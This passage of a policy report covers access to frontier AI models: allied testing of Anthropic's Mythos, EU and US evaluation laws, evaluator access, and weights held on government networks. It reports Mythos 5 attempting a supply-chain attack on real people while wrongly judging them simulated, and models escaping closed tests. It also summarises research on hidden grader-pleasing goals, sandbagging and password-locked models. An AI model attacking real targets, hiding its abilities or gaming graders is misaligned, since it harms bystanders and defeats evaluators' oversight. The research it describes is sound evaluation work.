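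The official's claim is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, unless American testers had already finished with it. The request also came late for some models. Anthropic and OpenAI had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Once a model is on sale, British testers can buy an ordinary account, but not one with reduced safeguards.

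The White House soon changed its mind. On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep testing models before release. He was "very confident" about the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Neither that article nor The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) mentions whether the institute would also receive Mythos 5.1.

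Anthropic has since reorganized Glasswing into three tiers, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and future models, according to Anthropic (2026). If foreign agencies qualify, ENISA may now be able to gain access to Mythos 5.1.

All of these disputes were about use access. No public account of them describes a foreign government inspecting Mythos's internals or holding a copy of its weights. The British institute has studied the model closely, including the reasoning it writes out before acting, but that reasoning is output text that can be read without the weights. Use access also ends whenever the developer switches the model off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June.

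### The case for giving allies access

Defenders in allied countries protect networks that connect to American ones. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, told Schaefer that European banks run aging software in a highly connected financial system, where one failure could set off others. Large American banks already had access to Mythos, but a successful attack on a European bank could still easily cost its American partners money.

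Europe benefits from Glasswing without joining it. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, users in Paris get the same update as users in Chicago. But nobody in the program is likely to check a French ministry's own software or the code a German bank wrote for itself in the 1990s. Narayan said two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems.

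Woodward and Rogoyski point out that routine security work, such as sorting through logs, deciding which fixes to install first and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model, and that basic failings still account for most successful break-ins. A ministry that has not installed last year's updates gains little from a list of new flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about what happens later if attackers keep getting stronger models through jailbreaks and open weights while defenders in some countries cannot get them.

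Allies also add testing capacity. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, Washington was asking companies to keep their models from the stronger team. A second team may also notice problems the first missed, especially if it designs its own tests.

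The institute's work on Mythos 5 is a good example. During a hacking test in July, the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic and its customers would want to know about this behaviour regardless of which government's testers found it.

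The remaining argument is that allies who can't rely on American models will build their own or use Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski compare Mythos to GPS, the US satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. After the June order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

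The comparison with Galileo is limited because a navigation system keeps working for years after a country has paid for it, while a frontier model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. A threat to buy a model elsewhere is more believable than a threat to build one. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from China's Alibaba, and that exclusion will make other countries more reluctant to depend on closed American models.

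### The case for withholding it

Each new recipient adds a risk of leaks. The weights are hard to steal through an account, but someone who steals the password can use the model until the company notices, and a list of unfixed flaws is valuable even without access to the model. However, the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview that Anthropic disclosed in August came through its own data-labelling contractors, not a foreign government.

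The risk that one more organization adds depends on how many already have access. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. With 50 organizations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39.5 percent, and one more raises it to 40.1 percent. With 200 organizations, one more raises it only from 86.6 to 86.7 percent. If a single leak would cause most of the damage, the case for turning away one careful agency was already weak in April and became weaker when Glasswing expanded in June.

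ENISA might be a bigger risk than an average company, because foreign spies are more interested in it and because 27 member states may want to see what it finds. Anthropic could limit the risk by naming the people allowed to log in, but it has less control over what ENISA does with the results.

An ally that receives Mythos for defense could also use it to break into other countries' systems. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An allied intelligence service would find the model just as useful, and might choose targets that the US government would prefer it left alone. As long as the ally has only an account, Anthropic can watch for such use and close the account. That protection would be weaker if the ally insisted on keeping its use private.

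The July incident also gives some support to withholding access, because a testing team can cause harm by accident. But Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models reached the open internet during its own supposedly closed tests. The danger comes from poorly contained testing, which American testers need to fix as much as British ones do.

The White House's stated reason was to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A short head start is reasonable if a model can find many unknown flaws and American agencies need time to fix them. It is less clear why giving a small British testing team access in the meantime would endanger those agencies, when the two countries' intelligence services have shared secrets for decades.

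The delay also matters because pre-release testing is useful only if it finishes before the model is released. If American officials took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and the company launched the model on day 31, the British institute would have no time to test it. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time.

Some Americans object more to the institute's influence than to the risk. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can therefore look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thinks any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years is "unserious". The October reversal counts against that forecast so far, but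 Narayan's caution suggests he doesn't entirely dismiss it.

Access can also be used to bargain over regulation. The Next Web reports that Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less. The European Commission has ruled out such a trade, and its spokesperson told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

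### Guarantees, local hosting and pooled capacity

Allied governments and analysts have proposed several ways to make access more dependable. The proposals differ mainly in who would hold the weights, and therefore in whether the US government could still cut off an ally's access.

| Arrangement | Who would hold the weights | Effect of a US order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed accounts | The American developer | Access ends, unless Washington keeps its promise |
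| American developer runs the model in a data center in the allied country | The American developer, abroad | The developer has to switch the model off |
| Ally runs a licensed copy of a closed model | The ally | The copy still works, though using it may break the license |
| Ally runs an open-weight model | The ally, like anyone else who downloads it | The copy still works |
| Allies pool money and chips to train their own model | The allies | The model still works, but the allies may lose access to American chips |

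The simplest of these options is a guarantee of continued access, which would not require sharing the weights. It would have to come from the U.S. government, because Anthropic must obey American law whatever its contracts promise. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who lost access to Fable and Mythos in June generally had no contractual remedy. The guarantee could set public criteria for a cutoff, require notice, and exempt named agencies such as ENISA, much as the letter of June 26 exempted selected American organizations.

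A German Marshall Fund article proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls and agree on common standards for access. At the G7 summit in June, officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, and the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for a US-led coalition with structured access to advanced models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set the standards rather than have them imposed.

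The United States could break any such promise in a crisis, which is when allies would need it most. The promise is more believable if breaking it would hurt the United States. Allies such as the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea have leverage because they supply important parts of the chip industry. Countries without such leverage may have to offer something else, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted limits on technology cooperation with China in return for American chips.

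If Anthropic operated Mythos in a data center near London, British data could stay in Britain, but the company would still control the model and would have to switch it off if the US government ordered it to. Britain would need custody of a working copy to be safe from such an order. Confidential computing might let Britain run a copy that its own staff couldn't read, but whoever held the encryption keys could still disable it.

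The worry about leaks is also strongest when a government holds the weights itself, since nobody can recall stolen weights. A government that wanted to run Mythos on its own machines would probably have to show that it could protect the weights at least as well as Anthropic does. Anthropic's defenses are not yet designed to stop the most capable states from stealing them.

Governments can run open-weight models without needing permission. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the machines to run them, because a download site could become unavailable. Open-weight models are less capable than Mythos, however. Kimi K3 cannot replace Mythos for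 finding new software flaws, but it may be good enough for much routine defense.

Pooling would let several countries share the cost. The EU's InvestAI program plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would have fewer chips in total than Colossus 2, a single American site with some 550,000, and Europe would still have to import the chips. Such centers could operate without American weights, either by running open-weight models for many governments or by training a European model if the countries agreed to develop one together.

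Countries could also pool their testers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national program for testing models and training people to operate them would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which is a lot for a small country but little for a group of countries. A shared team would need only accounts to use the models, with safeguards reduced for some tests. It would still depend on American developers to provide those accounts before a model's release, and on the US government not to object.

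## Laws that let regulators demand weights and code

British and American officials test new models by agreement with the developers. The European Commission also sought voluntary access to Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026, but the company held back, and the Commission had no legal power to compel it. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to require access to general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task). Two bills in the US Congress would also make access compulsory, though for different people and on different terms.

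### The EU's power to evaluate a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check that its developer complies with the act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The office can request access through an API, the interface that other programs use to send a model prompts, or through other technical means, including source code. Under the text at ai-act-law.eu, it can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can investigate systemic risks without meeting that condition, typically after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists.

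The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for applying Article 92, which doesn't itself mention weights. The regulation lists the kinds of access that the Commission may require, including access to source code, weights, and the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. This may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission must specify what it wants in each case, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

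The regulation leaves open whether the weights may leave the developer's machines. "Access to model weights" could mean running experiments on them in California or receiving a copy in Brussels. Developers may not impose technical limits that "materially impede" an evaluation. Anthropic's staff need a second person's approval to access the weights, so the same rule for a Commission evaluator looks reasonable. A limit on outbound data that stopped the evaluator from taking a copy would be harder to judge, because it would impede the evaluation only if the evaluation needed a copy.

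A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

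The detailed rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This exception covers few of the strongest models, since nearly all of them are newer.

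No evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to use the power, because four months is a short time and the Commission doesn't have to announce a request.

The Article 92 power would not have solved the EU's problem with Mythos, because it covers only evaluations of the model itself, and ENISA wanted to use the model to find flaws in European software. A request could also conflict with American law. If the power had existed in June, a request for Mythos 5 would have required Anthropic to do something the Commerce Department had just forbidden it to do without a license.

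### How the Commission must protect what it sees

Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the law to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may ask only for data they strictly need. They must also take adequate cybersecurity measures and delete the data once they no longer need it.

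Outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission have the same duties. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security protocols and consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Reviewing contracts is a sensible precaution against bias, but it could leave fewer experts to choose from, because many people who can evaluate frontier models learned how by working with the companies that build them.

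Neither Article 78 nor the implementing regulation specifies a level of security, and "adequate" security could be very different for a technical manual and a copy of a frontier model. The Commission could use RAND's scale to define the word more precisely, for example by promising to hold weights only on systems at least as secure as the developer's own.

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. There is a good reason for this, since it keeps the test questions secret. But logs are among the most basic defenses against theft, and RAND asks for a record of access to the weights even at SL1. Without logs, it would be hard to detect an evaluator whose laptop had been hacked. Keeping a cap on outgoing data would be a partial solution, because it limits how much an evaluator can take and does not record the questions.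 Another is to encrypt the logs and give the key to a third party, who would release it only if there were signs of a theft.

Code can also leak if the Commission brings a case. A company accused of violating the act can have its outside lawyers and technical experts examine the Commission's unredacted file, including documents that other companies supplied. They may not pass the documents on, and for three years after the investigation they must report any job they take with the accused company or another in the same market. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. Competition cases use similar arrangements, but someone who has read a rival's training method will still know it after changing jobs.

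### Security duties for developers in Europe and California

The AI Act also requires developers to adequately protect any models that carry systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Under the code, a company sets a security goal that covers at least insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers it expects. It keeps a register of every place it stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights, and gives access only to the people and software that need it. It reviews those permissions at least every six months. The code also includes limits on how much data interfaces can send out, background checks, independent security reviews, and measures against models copying themselves. A model is exempt if it is less capable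 than one that anyone can download. This exemption is similar to the one in the American export rule of 2025.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover threats from employees who can reach the weights, which fits poorly with a code of practice that lists insiders as a threat. But the code doesn't define how capable an insider the company must be able to stop, so Anthropic could argue that two-party authorization is enough.

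California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is much less specific. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum security standard, so a company with modest security can comply by describing it accurately.

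SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Developers would therefore not have to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service that used the model without hurting anyone. The law also doesn't give California's officials the right to examine the weights.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and foreign laws and found that nearly all of them require developers to protect weights. Far fewer give a regulator the right to see the weights, perhaps because describing a company's security is much easier than taking responsibility for a copy of its model.

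### The bills in Congress

The broadest American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On request, developers would have to give the department whatever the program needs, which may include a model's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. Nobody could release a model, even as open weights, without complying.

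The fine would be at least $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year. A large developer could afford that, so the ban on releasing the model is the stronger penalty.

The bill would require developers to "provide" these materials, which suggests handing over copies rather than allowing an inspection. Yet it has no rules on how the department must store the copies, who may see them or when to delete them. Other federal laws forbid officials to disclose trade secrets, and the department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. Still, a law that gave one department the weights of several leading models should set a standard for protecting them.

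In its 2025 commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, welcomed the U.S. Senate bill as a foundation for governing AI and found only "a handful of small issues". The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

The leading bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, would give private inspectors access. Sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, it would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The inspectors would report at least every six months on the models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

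A verifier could demand "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information it reasonably needed. That probably includes working with the weights, although the access clause doesn't name them. The developer could impose reasonable security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report would have to describe any significant limit on its access, so a company could not hide a refusal to let inspectors retrain a model. This arrangement suits inspection on the company's machines better than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does, and it creates no federal collection of weights.

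The bill is also stricter than SB 53 about theft, because it would count any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. It would override the state law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, but its requirement that developers describe how they protect nonpublic weights is worded almost the same as SB 53's. Federal officials could then set minimum requirements, which SB 53 does not do.

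| Law or bill | Who gets access | What they can ask for | How it must be protected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | API access, source code, weights, employee-level access | Confidentiality, adequate cybersecurity, deletion after use | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights, details of training | No rule in the bill | Proposed |
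| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Unredacted materials, records, staff, systems | Developer may set reasonable security rules | Proposed |
| California's SB 53 | No regulator | A published account of security practices | Developer must follow its published practices | In force since January 2026 |

Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which leaked in October. It too would require outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". One way to be less bothersome is to ask to see less, so weak licensing rules could reduce the depth of access even if the law set no limit on it. Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security were better than FRONTIER's.

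*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs describing the draft as a translation of the company's existing policy proposals into legislation. Those proposals, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, call for evaluators to have "sufficient access to frontier models", which could mean an account or permission to retrain the model. They would also have developers give a federal agency details of their security on request, which is much less than giving it the weights. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

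None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By September 17, the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that its committees approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* page showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee that month. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

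### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some trade agreements restrict what governments can demand. Software companies wanted protection from countries that might require them to hand over their code as a condition of entering the market, and might then pass it to local competitors.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, is a typical example. It bars each country from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. But a regulator or court may require the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorized disclosure.

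The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would test this clause if a Canadian company trained a large enough model. The company could release the model in the United States only if it agreed to supply the model's code on request, which looks like a condition for distribution. American officials could reply that testing one particular model is a "specific examination". That argument would be stronger if the bill contained safeguards for the code. A separate exception for essential security might also cover the bill, since that exception lets each country judge which measures are necessary.

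The agreement's source-code clause may not protect weights. Developers don't write weights as source code, and the agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, which doesn't describe a trillion numbers well. On that reading, a government could demand a company's weights more easily than the program that runs them, although the weights are usually worth more to a thief.

The USMCA also does not protect American developers from their own government or from the EU, which is not a party. The EU's agreement with Britain contains a similar clause, but its exceptions include courts, competition authorities and some regulators responsible for public safety online. The clause in the CPTPP, an older Pacific agreement, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for such clauses in World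 Trade Organization talks, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

These agreements would therefore rarely prevent an evaluation of a particular model. They are a bigger obstacle to a law requiring every foreign developer to deposit its code with the government in advance.

### How much access an evaluator needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators with only use access ("black-box" access), who can send prompts but do nothing else, will miss important problems. There are so many possible prompts that finding the few that make a model misbehave is largely trial and error. Someone who can run calculations on the weights can work out how small changes to a prompt would change the answer, and search in the most promising direction. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to be able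 to retrain the model and to see documents, training data and internal test results, which can show where to look for problems.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with a hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong, and asked four teams to find out what was odd about it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send prompts failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but it was a single contest with four teams. The successful teams also made good use of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

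*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest run by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which one team trained models to do badly on purpose and another tried to identify them. Methods based on prompting failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Reading the activations worked better but raised false alarms about honest models. Retraining a model on a single correct example reliably brought out the hidden ability, although it sometimes improved honest models too.

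Prompting is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous if the model does it in response. After Mythos completed a simulated attack on a network, the British testers did not need to see its weights to be certain that it could. If prompting fails to produce a dangerous result, that is much weaker evidence that the model cannot produce one, and regulators often need to know what a model cannot do before it is released.

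### A question that prompting cannot settle

Suppose a regulator tests a model's knowledge of advanced virology with 500 four-option questions, and it gets 125 right, the score expected from guessing. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have been trained to answer properly only when a prompt contains a secret password of ten letters and digits. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models with such passwords in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

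Without the password, both kinds of model guess, so asking a million more questions would not help tell them apart. Trying passwords would not help either. If the password is ten characters long and uses capital letters, small letters and digits, there are 62<sup>10</sup> possibilities, or about 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 27,000 years.

An evaluator with inspection access could retrain a temporary copy of the model on 10 of the questions with their correct answers, then ask it the other 490. If it got 80 percent right, the knowledge must have been in the model already, because 10 answers cannot teach the virology needed for 490 different questions. To check that the questions don't share an accidental clue, the evaluator could give the same training to an older model known to lack the knowledge, whose score should stay near 25 percent.

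A large jump in the score after retraining would show that the model had the ability, but not that anyone had hidden it deliberately. The ability matters more than the intent when deciding whether to release the model. If the score did not rise, the result would be less conclusive, because the retraining might have failed to bring out the ability.

The evaluator does not need a copy of the weights for any of this. The developer's machines could retrain a temporary copy, return 490 one-letter answers (less than half a kilobyte), and then delete the copy.

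### Inspection on the developer's machines

Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement. For more sensitive work, evaluators could visit a secure room at the company, under contracts that penalize leaks.

Anthropic began something similar with METR in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls the access "employee-like" and says it granted it because it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The same applies to regulators, who could win a legal right to inspect activations before they have anyone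 able to interpret them.

METR's first report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did not depend mainly on weights, because the question is as much about how the company works as about any one model. A regulator investigating the same question would learn more from FRONTIER's access to records and staff than from a copy of the model.

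Inspectors who examine a model on the developer's machines must place some trust in the developer, which could give them a weaker model than the one it sells. Comparing digital fingerprints of the tested weights and the weights on the company's public servers can help. If the fingerprints match, the files are the same, but someone independent would have to check that the machines report the fingerprints accurately.

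Inspectors on site also learn a lot of know-how. Anthropic dealt with this by reserving the right to redact non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it supports.

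When outsiders are allowed to see so much, some of what they report has to be redacted, but under a private agreement the company being inspected has the final say over what the public learns. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials and attorneys general from participating states challenge a redaction as too broad. The Commerce Department would then have 30 days to decide and could read the full report first.

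## Model weights on military and nuclear-laboratory networks

Evaluators can usually work with model weights that stay on the developer's machines, but a nuclear weapons laboratory needs the weights on its own network because its questions contain secrets that may not leave it. In May 2025, OpenAI staff therefore took the weights of o3, one of the company's strongest models at the time, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

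### The delivery to Los Alamos

The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia processors suited to AI. OpenAI had announced in January 2025, in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, that it would work with Microsoft to put a reasoning model on the machine. Los Alamos shares Venado with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories.

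Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado machine to a classified network in 2025. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described the move as under way on May 1, and in late August the laboratory announced that o3 was running there (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vox dates the move to August, after some months of general research. The laboratory wanted to use the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

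Scientists doing that work cannot paste classified data into a chat window that sends it to OpenAI's servers, so the laboratory has to run the model on its own computers. Vox describes those computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so someone has to bring the weights in by hand. The draft SL5 standard requires the same method for any data too large for its egress limit. Carrying the weights keeps them off public networks, but someone could steal the drive, which explains the guards.

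Neither the laboratory's August announcement nor OpenAI's account of the agreement specifies who controls the copy. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called Venado "a government computing resource", so the government and the contractor that manages the laboratory for it appear to have physical custody. OpenAI presumably still owns the model and licenses its use. For nuclear security work, the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. This wording could mean that OpenAI can veto a use or only that it can comment on one.

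Demand was heavy from the start. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several unclassified projects, which is one reason the laboratory is getting two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, presented plans for both machines in July (NNSA 2026).

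OpenAI's other work with the national laboratories has mostly involved accounts. It signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy in December 2025 that left specific projects to later agreements (OpenAI, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*, 2025). In July 2026, the company promised about 2,000 researchers at laboratories and universities $4 million worth of access to its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) also promises some laboratory leaders early access to selected models.

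### What the developer loses when the state holds the weights

On an isolated network, OpenAI cannot log prompts, add filters or cut off a user on its own, the way it can with an ordinary account. Its researchers with security clearances may be able to see some of the work at Los Alamos, but only what the laboratory shows them.

OpenAI then has to rely mainly on its contract to enforce its usage rules. It would have to find out about a violation, and most of the people who could report one aren't allowed to discuss their work with outsiders. If it sued, much of the evidence would be classified. Its best leverage is probably its ability to withhold newer models. A copy on an isolated network doesn't improve, and the o3 weights were already about a year and a half old by December 2026. A laboratory that wants a newer model has to stay on good terms with OpenAI or find another supplier.

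A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are copied to a government network. A government could train them out, but it may prefer to ask the developer for a model that refuses less often. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document in which the Defense Department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, the news site Biddle writes for, got the document through a lawsuit over government records.

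OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then hours later said to disregard that. We therefore can't tell what OpenAI agreed to, but neither party denies that the department proposed the wording. There are innocent reasons to want it; for example, a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal unit. But the same change could remove an obstacle to an unlawful order.

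A government can also use a model on a classified network without holding the weights itself. Amazon and Microsoft run isolated data centers for secret government work, and a developer can install its model there. As at Los Alamos, the prompts stay on the classified network, so the developer's ordinary staff can't read them. The main difference is that a company operates the machines. Its cleared employees can update the model, keep filters running and, if the contract allows, stop the service.

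This gives the developer's rules some technical support, though less than the developer would have on its own servers. The cloud company decides whether to act on a breach, and it may have far larger government contracts than the one in dispute. One reason a military might insist on custody of the weights is to prevent a private company from switching off a system that troops rely on. The classified tests in the federal review of new models raise the same choice on a smaller scale.

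### The two uses Anthropic refused

In 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to develop military prototypes of their models. Early in 2026, the Pentagon tried to broaden those agreements and put the models on its classified networks. Its talks with Anthropic broke down over who would set the limits on the models' use.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept that language.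 Anthropic refused on February 26.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits in a public statement that day. He thought current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, although he accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be needed. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a contract that allows every lawful use would let them use AI to combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

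Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, and that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In court, a Justice Department lawyer argued that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She added that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of".

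The worry about a veto is reasonable, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work, and a refusal in the middle of one could cost lives. But it is a reason to choose another supplier or to agree in advance on what the model will do. Hidden restrictions are a more technical problem, because nobody can find out everything a model will refuse by reading its weights. This is true of any company's model, including one whose contract allows every lawful use. Anthropic's two limits, by contrast, were written into its terms, where the department could read them.

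### The designation and the lawsuits

The administration did more than end the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 27 and March 3 President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days, or until September 2, to remove Anthropic's products.

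Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. It has done better in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her in March and ruled for the company in late August, calling the government's supporting record "slim". She found that neither the Constitution nor the law the government had invoked allows "sweeping penalties" based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the administration, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

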